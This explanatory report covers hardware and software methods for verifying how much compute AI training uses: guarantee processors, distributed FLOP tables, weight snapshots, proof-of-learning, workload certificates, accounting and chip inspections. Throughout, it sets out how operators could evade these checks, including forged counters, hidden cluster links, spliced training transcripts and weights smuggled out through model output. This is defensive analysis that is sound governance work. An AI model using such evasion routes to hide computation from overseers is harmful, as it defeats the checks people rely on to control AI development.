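The first design spreads thousands of small security blocks over the chip. Each block has its own usage allowance, which falls as the chip works, and can stop part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single tamper-proof barrier surrounds them. Ansari rates off-switches of this kind as "requires R&D" and cites Barnett and colleagues' finding that on-chip mechanisms have no working prototypes.

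A guarantee processor is a separate processor, housed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. It is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much passing all the chip's traffic through it would slow the system. Ansari again rates claims backed by such a processor as "requires R&D".

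Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which many workloads already use to send data between servers. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. In either place, the processor needs a source for its FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne suggest performance counters, kernel code or power use, so any errors in the chosen source would affect the count. They mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements.

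The third option is to adapt the performance counters that GPUs already have. The RAND analysis that Ansari cites also lists H100 counters for instructions and for traffic between chips. This is the cheapest option, and Ansari recommends it for near-term domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate. For international agreements, Ansari recommends guarantee processors. Ansari does not rate this option separately but considers it the weakest against a hostile operator, because engineers designed the counters for debugging.

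*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that someone with privileged control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. NVIDIA also turns the counters off in full confidential mode, but a periodic attested report would need attestation and counting at the same time.

Of the three options, existing counters have been tested most in practice. Pedersen and colleagues describe their use across large fleets, and Wassermann and colleagues used the H100's energy total in production. Both groups relied on ordinary monitoring software, which an operator could alter, and neither built a protected meter that signs its own readings.

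Monfared and colleagues tested a way to estimate GPU use without trusted counters. A verifier sends the GPU a task, such as multiplying two matrices generated from a random number, then checks the answer and how long it took. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer takes longer. They tried several kinds of task, including one that checks whether data is in the GPU's own memory, and found that delays can reveal patterns of use. They describe the results as indicators rather than proofs. Each test shows how busy the GPU was at that moment, so a verifier would need many tests to estimate a month's work. Each test also uses computing time and power.

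## How can the work of thousands of chips be added up for one model?

Suppose every chip in a cluster has an accurate meter and reports on time. The verifier adds up a month of readings from 20,000 chips and gets 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That could be one model at twice the European threshold or ten models at a fifth of it each. The meters record how much each chip computed but not which chips worked on the same model, so their sum is a total for the fleet, not for any one model.

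The fleet's total is an upper limit on the computation used by any model trained entirely on those chips in that month. To work out how much one model used within that limit, the verifier depends on the operator's account of which chips did what. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two ways that account could be false. A developer could pass training off as serving, though records of which chips were connected might expose this. The developer could also describe several successive training runs as unrelated when each one continues the last. Connection records would not help much with this, because each run would look complete in itself.

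*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the FLOP count to the data instead of the chip, in a record called a "receipt". If three chips put X, Y and Z FLOP into a result, its receipt shows X + Y + Z. The difficulty is that chips in a training run repeatedly exchange results, so the same work can appear in many receipts.

### A processor on the network path

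A device can attach a receipt to every result only if it handles all the data that enters or leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne assign this to the guarantee processor, and they call a version that sits directly on the data path an "interlock". The interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, which would make the interlock easier to adapt to new chips and require less information from their designers.

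The interlocks also encrypt the traffic between them, so the operator cannot edit a receipt in transit. Before a run, the operator declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to, generates a random session key, and sends them that key in encrypted form. Undeclared chips cannot read the messages.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all 900 gigabytes a second of traffic over an H100's NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Encrypting the slower connection to the wider network, which carries 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5%. Modern network cards already have dedicated encryption circuits, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card. Amazon already uses its own network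 cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart.

In NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, however, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, and the network cards carry only traffic to other racks. Baker and colleagues consider it "very difficult" to tap links such as NVLink and more practical to tap network cards and switches. A design based on network cards could still work if it treated the rack as one source, with a single count for all 72 GPUs and a single enclosure around them. Every result that left the rack would then carry the rack's full count, even if only a few of the GPUs had worked on it.

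Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them, such as adding up results from many chips. These switches would need their own guarantee processors, because they have to decrypt the data first.

### Why a single running total fails

The simplest receipt, a single number for the total FLOP behind a piece of data, can count the same work twice, as Petrie and Aarne show. Chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B. Chip B does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

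The error grows quickly when chips exchange results repeatedly, as they do in training. Suppose that in each round, two chips each do 1,000 FLOP, swap results, and add the other's total to their own. After ten rounds, each chip's total would be about 2 million FLOP, although the two chips together did only 20,000.

Keeping the larger of the two totals, instead of adding them, would undercount the work. If chip A does 2,000 FLOP and chip B separately does 1,000, a result that combines their work took 3,000 FLOP but would be recorded as 2,000.

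### The distributed count, step by step

Petrie and Aarne avoid both errors by keeping a separate count for each source. Their method works as follows:

1. The operator switches each chip off for long enough to empty its memory, then switches it on again. This removes any earlier results, which would otherwise enter the run with no FLOP recorded against them.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session identifier and sets the count for that session to zero. The count then rises as the chip works.
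3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its whole table of counts in front of the message.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any sources it did not already have. For a source that is in both tables, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, the guarantee processor can attach a signed certificate that contains the table.

If T(s) is a chip's count for source s, the rule for an incoming message is:

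new T(s) = the larger of own T(s) and received T(s)

The compute behind the chip's data is then the sum of T(s) over all sources. When two values for one source differ, taking the larger is safe. Both must be readings of the same counter, and a session's count never falls, so the larger value is the later reading and already includes the smaller one.

The table below continues the example with a third chip. Each cell shows the counts that a chip holds after the event.

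| Event | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three restart | A 0 | B 0 | C 0 |
| A does 2,000 FLOP and sends data to B | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 0 | C 0 |
| B does 1,000 and sends data to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | C 0 |
| C does 4,000 and sends data to B | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 4,000 | C 4,000 |
| A does another 500 | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 4,000 | C 4,000 |
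| B sends data to A | A 2,500, B 1,000, C 4,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 4,000 | C 4,000 |

In the third row, chip A's total is correctly 3,000. If chip A exports a model after the fifth event, the certificate shows 3,500 FLOP. The three meters add up to 7,500 at that point, but chip C's 4,000 FLOP could not have influenced the model. After the last event, chip C's work could have influenced a model exported by chip A, so chip A's total rises to 7,500. Chip B's message also contains an old reading of 2,000 for chip A, which chip A discards because its own reading is higher.

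Exported data needs the full table because someone may later combine it with other data. Suppose chip A exports its data after the fifth event, with a total of 3,500, and chip B exports its data with a total of 7,000. Adding the totals gives 10,500, but merging the tables gives the correct total, 2,500 + 1,000 + 4,000 = 7,500. Merging would also give the total for a large model whose weights are spread over many chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could also keep the details private by stating only that a model's total is below some limit. That would be enough for a finished model, but anyone who trained it further would need the table again.

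A chip often keeps computing while it sends a long message, so work done after the table went out could still affect the end of the message. Petrie and Aarne would add an allowance to the chip's own count in advance and stop the message if the chip exceeded it. The guarantee processor would also hold back incoming data until the message was complete. At the effective speed assumed in the 58-day example, a one-millisecond allowance is 4 × 10^11 FLOP. The allowances for a million chips would total only 4 × 10^17 FLOP, because the receivers keep the highest count and the extra amounts do not accumulate.

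### The size of the table and of a full log

Each entry uses 16 bytes for the session identifier and 12 for the count, so a table for a million sources uses about 30 megabytes. A table for the 50,000 chips in the 58-day example uses about 1.4 megabytes.

The alternative is to log every operation and work out afterwards which ones contributed to the model. At 10 kilobytes a second per chip, the log for 100,000 chips would grow by 1 gigabyte a second. For a million chips, it would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, which Petrie and Aarne note is faster than a solid-state drive can write. The 58-day run would produce about 2.5 petabytes, and each guarantee processor would need a full copy to trace a result by itself. The table stays small because it records only how much work each source has done, not what the operations were.

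The table grows with the number of sessions, so restarts make it longer. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If every interruption had forced all the chips to start new sessions, the final table would have had about 7.5 million entries and taken up about 210 megabytes, which would still be easy to store.

Sending the table could be a bigger problem than storing it. Petrie and Aarne consider its 30 megabytes insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically send each other. The table would add 3% to a 1-gigabyte message, but it would quadruple the size of a 10-megabyte one. Leaving out unchanged entries would save little in a busy cluster, where most counts are constantly rising. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips. The groups would have to stay separate,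 or the double counting would return.

### What the count assumes

Petrie and Aarne assume that each guarantee processor has a correct count for its own chip, and the distributed method does not check this. If every local meter reads 20% too low, the model's total will also be 20% too low, however many chips took part.

Even an accurate total can exceed the developer's figure if the developer leaves out repeated calculations. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), give the example of a declared training run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. At the same ratio, a developer who honestly declared 8 × 10^24 would receive a certificate for 1.2 × 10^25, and only the second figure is above the European threshold.

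The method also counts all work that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. In the last row of the example, chip A's total would include chip C's 4,000 FLOP even if chip B had sent chip A only a status message. An operator running several projects in one cluster would have to keep each project's traffic separate, or each model's total would rise towards the total for the whole fleet.

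The total will instead be too low if data travels by a route that no guarantee processor monitors. If chip C had sent its result to chip B over a hidden cable, chip B's total would have been 3,000 instead of 7,000. One hidden link can remove far more than the sending chip's own work, because the missing table would also have listed everything that chip received from others. Petrie and Aarne name secret "bridge devices" between supposedly separate clusters as a possible attack. Data from outside the cluster raises a similar problem, since it may contain the results of earlier computing.

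A compromised guarantee processor could do similar damage. In the proposed encryption scheme, a chip uses one session key for all its recipients, so any recipient could forge messages in its name. A forged table could not lower a count the receiver already had, but it could leave out sources new to the receiver. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each processor also periodically sign a summary of its past messages with its private key, which the recipients do not have.

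*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and giving the verifier hashes of the traffic. This avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust, and simple optical splitters would let each side check the other's equipment. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes taps as the default way to collect evidence. But taps at the boundary do not show which chips inside worked together, so a compute total would have to count the whole data centre as one source. Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the internal network to later work.

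Catching everything is hard even at the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (roughly a word or part of a word) that a model writes. At that rate, an operator with 200,000 GPUs serving users at full capacity could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The distributed count would still work as long as the hidden data passed between guarantee processors, because the table accompanies every message regardless of its content.

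### Work on results that nobody sends

Petrie and Aarne claim that the table covers all the work that could have shaped the data, except any work a chip did on messages it never sent. Their example is failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning, the worked solutions that developers use as training data.

Suppose 100 chips each spend 10^18 FLOP on a hard problem, and only one finds a solution and sends it to the chips that train the model. The search took 10^20 FLOP, but the table for the training data shows 10^18, because the other 99 chips sent nothing and so passed on no counts. If a single chip had made all 100 attempts, its count would have included the failures. A developer could therefore keep the total low by splitting the search across chips. The fleet's total would still include the missing work, but the verifier would need other evidence to connect that work with the model.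 A compute rule would also have to state whether failed attempts count.

### How close the method is to working hardware

The distributed count is still a design. Petrie and Aarne call their description a sketch and report no implementation. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge open problems, including computing that enters a run disguised as training data.

Petrie and Aarne think their proposed development programme would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They estimate 10 to 40 person-years to design an open-source guarantee processor, and about 24 more for a system that records operations and checks that they happened as declared. Basic checks, such as counting the FLOP behind an output, would take another 4 person-years once the rest was ready. If the parts fitted easily into existing servers, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait until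 chip designers built the processor into new products. Ansari cites a slower estimate for on-chip mechanisms in general, in which leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month test programme that may be the closest project to a working distributed count. One team builds a system and another tries to break it. The first design includes a programmable network card that monitors and restricts traffic, and a control module that signs power readings. A distributed count could use both, but would also need software to keep the tables and merge them from chip to chip.

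## How can a verifier tell which workload ran and which model it produced?

A verifier cannot tell a month of training from an equally busy month of serving by FLOP count alone, even if the count is accurate. It also needs evidence from the work itself. Researchers have proposed copying weights from the chips' memory, having the chips sign a record of each workload, and repeating part of the declared work.

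### Weight snapshots

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into shards and put one on each chip. The shards change at every training step but stay the same while the chips serve a finished model.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* builds on this difference. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard to the operator's storage. It also hashes the shard and keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The verifier can later demand the saved copy and check it against the hash.

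Snapshots of a chip's weights have to be taken at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each one. They also have to be rare, since freezing one chip can hold up all the others in the training run. Shavit's calculations assume one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. At that rate, a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one snapshot in 30 days (1 − e^(−0.1 × 30)), and 10,000 chips would take about 30,000 snapshots over the same period.

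A shard of a model's weights identifies a training run because nobody could arrive at the same values by chance. Even if each weight were a single bit, a shard of a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible values.

The firmware needs the location of the weights, but different programs store them in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the program along with the memory, so that the verifier can work out the location later. Recognising the other work that AI chips run, such as climate models, is harder, and there is no simple way to do it. Until there is, some chips would have to be exempt, and the verifier would learn nothing about them.

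On a chip that only serves the approved model, every snapshot should match that model. If a snapshot doesn't match, the operator has to explain where the weights came from.

### Training transcripts and partial retraining

The explanation is a training transcript, which the operator saves during every run. It contains the settings, the training data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Small runs need transcripts too, because a verifier cannot tell from a shard alone how large a run it came from.

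Transcripts take up a lot of space. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and a checkpoint stores 12 bytes for each, 4 for the weight and 8 for two running averages that the training software keeps. One checkpoint would take 12 terabytes, and a thousand would take 12 petabytes.

Repeating the whole run to check whether it produces the snapshot would take as much computation as the original training, and the result would not match exactly. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100 million + 1 − 100 million gives 0, because 100 million + 1 is rounded to 100 million, while 100 million − 100 million + 1 gives 1. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and each small difference carries over into the next training step.

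Shavit therefore adapts a method from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), that are *k* training steps apart. Starting from W_i, the verifier repeats those steps with the recorded data and settings and gets W′_(i+k). The segment passes if

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the recorded and repeated weights, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will attribute to rounding. The verifier needs the same tolerance when comparing retrained weights with a snapshot. Their hashes would differ, so the verifier first checks the operator's saved copy against the chip's hash and then compares that copy with the retrained shard.

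Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random, using about 2% of the run's compute. If 100 segments are false, the chance of picking at least one is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). If only one is false, the chance is 2%. An operator could exploit this by joining the first half of one run to the second half of another, which leaves a single false segment where they meet.

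### How an operator could fake a transcript

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who owns a model when a thief has the finished weights and tries to fake a training history for less than the cost of training. Under a rule on compute use, the likely cheat is the developer who trained the model. That developer knows the true history and, as Shavit points out, may be willing to pay double to hide a forbidden run.

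Even someone who has stolen a model can fake a proof-of-learning. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to do this with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. The new attacks also worked across different test settings, while the earlier ones often failed when the verifier changed the settings. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep learning works.

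*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) takes a more practical approach, retraining only a few suspicious segments and adding tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. One test looks for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's error rate, which could reveal that two runs were joined together. Another checks whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the transcript lists immediately before it, as it should because models tend to memorise data they have just seen.

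Baker and colleagues collect these and other constraints. The main ones work as follows:

| Way to fake the transcript | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Report one long run as several short ones | Starting weights must come from an agreed random generator |
| Join segments from different runs | Weights must not jump between checkpoints |
| Arrange the data to steer the model towards chosen weights | The data order must be verifiably random |
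| Add or leave out training data | Each checkpoint must have memorised its most recent data |
| Use code that copies in prepared weights | Code must have the structure of ordinary training |

The last constraint is necessary because a faithful rerun of dishonest code gives the expected result. For example, a program could hide finished weights in its "training data" and simply load them. Baker and colleagues would require each update to have the form

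W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

Each g is a gradient, the direction of change that the training software calculates from the current weights and a batch of data. The function u turns the gradients calculated so far into an update to the weights. The verifier could limit u to 10,000 characters of code, which is too short to hide a large model's weights.

Shavit also suggests having the chip log a hash of the settings and data before training starts. The operator doesn't yet know when the snapshots will happen or what weights they will capture, so they cannot prepare a false transcript that leads to those weights. Neither logging this hash in advance nor using a random data order is possible for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes.

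Choi and colleagues report that their combined methods address all attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the methods are still rules of thumb, and Baker and colleagues note that they have had only limited testing. The operator must commit to a transcript without knowing every test the verifier will use, which may deter some cheating.

The tolerance remains a weak point because ε must be large enough for honest operators to pass but small enough to catch forgeries. *OVIG* (2026) warns that this margin becomes easier to exploit as the segments get longer. Its method compares the gradients from the original and repeated training while allowing for differences between types of hardware. The alternative is to make training exactly repeatable, but *OVIG* describes this as difficult in systems optimised for speed.

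### Workload certificates

With snapshots, the operator has to reconstruct what happened from small samples. A chip could instead record each workload as it runs. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work on chips whose secure boot cannot be disabled without leaving evidence:

1. When loading a workload, the operator declares whether it is training or inference. The declaration also identifies the parts of memory, or the data packets, that will hold the weights, the training data and users' data. The operator doesn't need to declare the code separately, because the system software can see what the operator loads.
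2. The system software, meaning the firmware and operating system, checks the declaration against the code and the data. In training, for example, chips regularly combine their results in a characteristic exchange called all-reduce, and this exchange involves the weights.
3. The chip signs a certificate that links a trained model to its code and data, or a set of outputs to the model and inputs behind them. It can also certify the results of safety tests, or sign a log for the verifier to examine later.

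The software has to look inside the cluster because the files that enter and leave it may not reveal what it computed. An operator could encode a forbidden model in what looks like ordinary output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears among the inputs.

An operator can also undermine certificates by adding chips that don't issue them to a cluster. These chips can exchange data or send instructions without logging anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that each compliant chip should first check that the others run the required software, or that the main processor should list every chip in the certificate.

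The hardest step is checking the declaration, because nobody has a reliable way to identify weights and data that an operator tries to disguise. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. If the check misses the disguise, the chip will put a valid signature on a false description. The hardware is another obstacle. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale work on frontier models with several terabytes of weights. Certificates do not strictly require confidential computing, but without it the private checks would need another secure place to run.

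### Repeating declared work

A verifier can also check declared work without certificates or snapshots by rerunning part of it. This works for training, inference and some scientific computing. For inference, the verifier runs a random sample of the prompts through the declared model and compares the answers with the original ones.

Baker and colleagues say the verifier must show two things. The first, faithfulness, is that the declared work leads to the declared result, which the verifier can test by rerunning a sample. The second, uniqueness, is that there is no practical way to make a faithful declaration without doing the work. Constraints like those in the table are meant to ensure this. If the verifier can also account for all of the operator's computing, the operator has less left over for building a fake.

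Inference is easier to repeat exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes software that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step a GPU performs. With the right information about the original hardware and software, it reproduced the results to the last bit without requiring the operator to change the GPU's programs. Without exact matching, an operator could pass off hidden messages, or altered software that does extra computing, as rounding noise.

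Matching answers still do not prove that the chips did all the declared work. An operator might predict a model's answers with less computation than running the model takes, or run a job once and claim to have run it several times, then use the spare chip time to train another model. Baker and colleagues would therefore also check for duplicate jobs and require the operator to reproduce activations, the intermediate values inside the model.

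The verifier doesn't always have to rerun the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system in which the operator divides the model's layers into blocks and records the values that pass between them. The operator sends hashes of these values to the customer as the work proceeds. Later, the customer chooses a block and a range of training steps, and protected hardware recomputes only those. AFTUNE is designed for customers of AI companies, but a regulator could receive the hashes instead.

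### Tracing a model back through four stages

Most models are developed from earlier ones, so proving how a model was made may take several records. Suppose a developer trains a base model B, then continues its pretraining on computer code to get model C. The developer next turns C into model R through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores. In the last stage, called distillation, the developer has R write a large set of answers, D, and trains a smaller model S on them.

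If each certificate includes hashes of what went in and what came out, the records form a chain:

| Work | Starting weights | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random | Text | B |
| Continued pretraining | B | Code | C |
| Reinforcement learning | C | The model's attempts and their scores | R |
| Inference | R | Prompts | D |
| Distillation | Random | D | S |

A verifier who starts with S finds the hash of D in S's certificate, then looks for the certificate that lists D as its result, which leads to R. The hashes of the starting weights then lead back to C and B. The hashes must match exactly, so any change between stages needs its own record. For example, converting R to a smaller number format before it generates the answers would change its hash and, without a record, break the chain.

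The other kinds of evidence support some of these links better than others:

| Link | Snapshots with transcripts | Certificates | Repeating a sample only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights to B | Ties the chips to a run that leads to B | Signed record of the run | Shows that the sampled steps are repeatable, but not which chips did them |
| B to C | As above, if the second transcript starts from B | C's record has B as its start | As above |
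| C to R | Weaker, because the operator cannot commit to the data in advance | Chips can record the data as the model generates it | Can repeat sampled attempts and updates if the operator saved them |
| R to S | Shows that S learned from D, but not who wrote D | Complete only if the chips that wrote D issued certificates | Can test whether R gives the answers in D |

All the entries assume that the tests catch false transcripts and that the chips issue honest certificates.

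The link from R to S is the easiest to hide because S starts from new random weights, which contain no trace of R. An operator could claim to have bought D or collected it from the internet. Baker and colleagues would ask the operator to prove where a sample of the data came from by finding it in a public dataset, naming the outside supplier, or handing over the program that generated it. A supplier could still lie about where the data came from.

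Without a link from B to C, a developer could report continued pretraining as a new run with no history. Shavit's rule that every run must start from verifiably random weights prevents this, since the developer would have to present B and C as a single run. A chain of certificates would allow separate stages as long as the records link them. But if B were a model that the developer downloaded, the chain would stop there unless its original maker had also kept records. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference, which would expose such gaps. Whether the computing behind B and R counts towards S is a legal question.

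### Verifying inference only, or training as well

In late 2026, people working on verification disagreed about how much of this to attempt first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes inference-only verification, which would show that monitored chips only run permitted models, from training verification, which would show that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives an example of the first goal, in which verification could support the claim that certain computing "is only being used for inference and not training".

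The main argument for starting with inference is that it is easier to check than training. An approved model's weights don't change, so a verifier can keep one copy and needs only the prompt and some technical details to repeat an answer. To repeat a training step for the trillion-weight model, the verifier would need the 12-terabyte checkpoint from just before that step, or would have to retrain from an earlier one.

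According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running looks achievable with current methods and commercially useful. Customers could confirm they were using the version outside experts had tested, and developers could detect tampering. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. The workshop summary lists evidence about training, including how much computing it used, as a direction for future research.

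Some supporters of verifying inference first also want to verify training later. Lui notes that *AI 2040*, which includes a verification plan, proposes this order. One participant in the online discussion of MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommended the same order, with audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

Inference-only verification would be most useful under an international agreement to pause training. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the tools are not ready, so a pause would probably mean shutting down data centres. With working tools, the data centres could reopen, because it would be enough to prove that they served only approved models.

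Lui objects to staking most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but does not consider it useless or argue for going straight to training verification. Training verification is harder, but it would let some training continue. With only inference-only tools, governments could verify a ban on training at monitored sites but not a limit on its size. Audits of finished models could not verify such a limit either, because testing what a model can do does not reveal how many FLOP went into it.

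Permitted inference can also contribute to forbidden training. In the four-stage example, R's answers became the training data for S. A cluster that only ran R would pass a check that it ran only inference, even if its operator sent those answers to an unmonitored cluster for training.

For a rule like the European threshold, inference-only verification could still reduce the number of chips a verifier has to investigate. If an operator has 50,000 chips and proves that 40,000 of them served an approved model all month, the verifier only has to check the other 10,000 for training. But those 10,000 would be enough to cross the threshold in a month, as in the earlier example.

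## How would a verifier know that no chip and no hour was left out?

Proof that 40,000 chips spent the month serving an approved model does not show what the operator's other 10,000 chips did, or what ran on chips unknown to the verifier. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier has to account for all the work of the chips it knows about and establish that nobody has a large number of chips it does not know about.

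### A month of compute accounting

Compute accounting compares what the known chips could have done with what the operator says they did. The simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe counts chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies already bill. An electricity meter on each server's supply can show when the server was running. The verifier then converts the declared work into chip-hours:

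chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a given workload.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s and declares two workloads for a 30-day month, a training run of 4.32 × 10^24 FLOP and serving that took 2.88 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier has confirmed both by repeating samples. At the effective speed assumed in the 58-day example, about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP. The account looks like this:

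| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Capacity of the known chips (10,000 × 720 hours) | 7.2 |
| Less time switched off or idle, from the meters | 0.7 |
| Less declared training | 3.0 |
| Less declared serving | 2.0 |
| Unexplained remainder | 1.5 |

The remainder would be enough for about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the European threshold. If the figures are right, the operator cannot have done a whole secret run above the threshold on these chips in this month. Five such months would leave enough for one, so the verifier has to add up the remainders across months.

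### What the verifier has to assume about speed

The meters give the hours fairly reliably, but the speed is an assumption. The effect is easier to see in FLOP:

unexplained FLOP = active chip-seconds × effective speed − declared FLOP

The chips were active for 6.5 million chip-hours, or 2.34 × 10^10 chip-seconds, and the declared work comes to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The same month then gives very different results:

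| Assumed speed (FLOP per second) | Share of peak | Unexplained FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^14 | 31% | Almost none |
| 4 × 10^14 | 40% | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 10^14 | 61% | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| 9.89 × 10^14 | 100% | 1.6 × 10^25 |

To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier must be confident that the chips averaged less than about 74% of their peak. That confidence may be reasonable for a single month of 16-bit training, where Baker and colleagues put commonly achieved utilisation at around 50%. Over three such months, though, even 50% would leave room for 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Across all workloads, hardware and software, Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1% to around 90%.

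Assuming high utilisation also creates false alarms. If an operator declares all its work and its chips averaged 31%, a verifier who assumes 61% will wrongly conclude that more than 3 million chip-hours are missing. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilisation for each type of workload, using records of similar work or theoretical models, and helping operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation. They expect that significant error bars may remain.

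Their second version of accounting uses energy instead of hours to estimate how many operations the chips performed. The conversion from energy to operations depends on number format, clock speed and cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The verifier also needs a limit on repeated calculations, because an operator could otherwise blame any excess on them. Inference normally involves no repeated calculations, so energy-based accounting suits it better than training.

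An unexplained remainder justifies questions but does not prove a violation. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask the operator for clarification, then send more inspectors or run more checks at the facility concerned. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

### How many chips to inspect

Physical inspection gives the verifier evidence that does not depend on an estimate of speed. In Shavit's proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the verifier draws chips at random from a list of all the chips the operator owns. An inspector visits each selected chip, or the operator ships it to a neutral site. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the list, reads the hashes of the weight snapshots the chip has logged, and looks for signs of tampering. A single snapshot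 from a forbidden run is enough to expose the run, so the verifier has to find only one of the chips involved.

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, by an operator with 100,000 chips. The run lasts a year, each chip takes 0.1 snapshots a day on average, and the verifier inspects a new sample every 30 days. The number of inspections follows in five steps:

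1. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 a day. The run therefore needs at least 9.9 × 10^24 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 365) ≈ 314 chips.
2. The chance that a randomly drawn chip is one of them is 314 in 100,000, or 0.314%.
3. The chance that such a chip took a snapshot in the past 30 days is again 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.298% chance that any one inspection exposes the run.
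4. The chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − 0.00298)^*n*.
5. For a 90% chance of success, that figure must fall to 10%. This requires *n* = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections a year.

That is about 63 chips every 30 days, less than 1% of the fleet over the whole year. In general form, the number to inspect in each period is:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

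Here *p* is the desired probability of detection, *H* the compute of the run, *a* the FLOP one chip can do in a day, *T* the length of the run in days, *C* the number of chips on the list, *f* the snapshots per chip per day, and *T_m* the days between rounds of inspection.

By this formula, large runs are much easier to catch than small ones. In the same fleet, 60 inspections a year would be enough for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. For a run the size of GPT-3's, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the verifier would need 24,300, about a quarter of all the chips.

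Shavit assumes that the chips work at full speed, so the run needs fewer of them and the estimate is cautious. At the speed in the 58-day example, the run would need about 785 chips, and 308 inspections would be enough.

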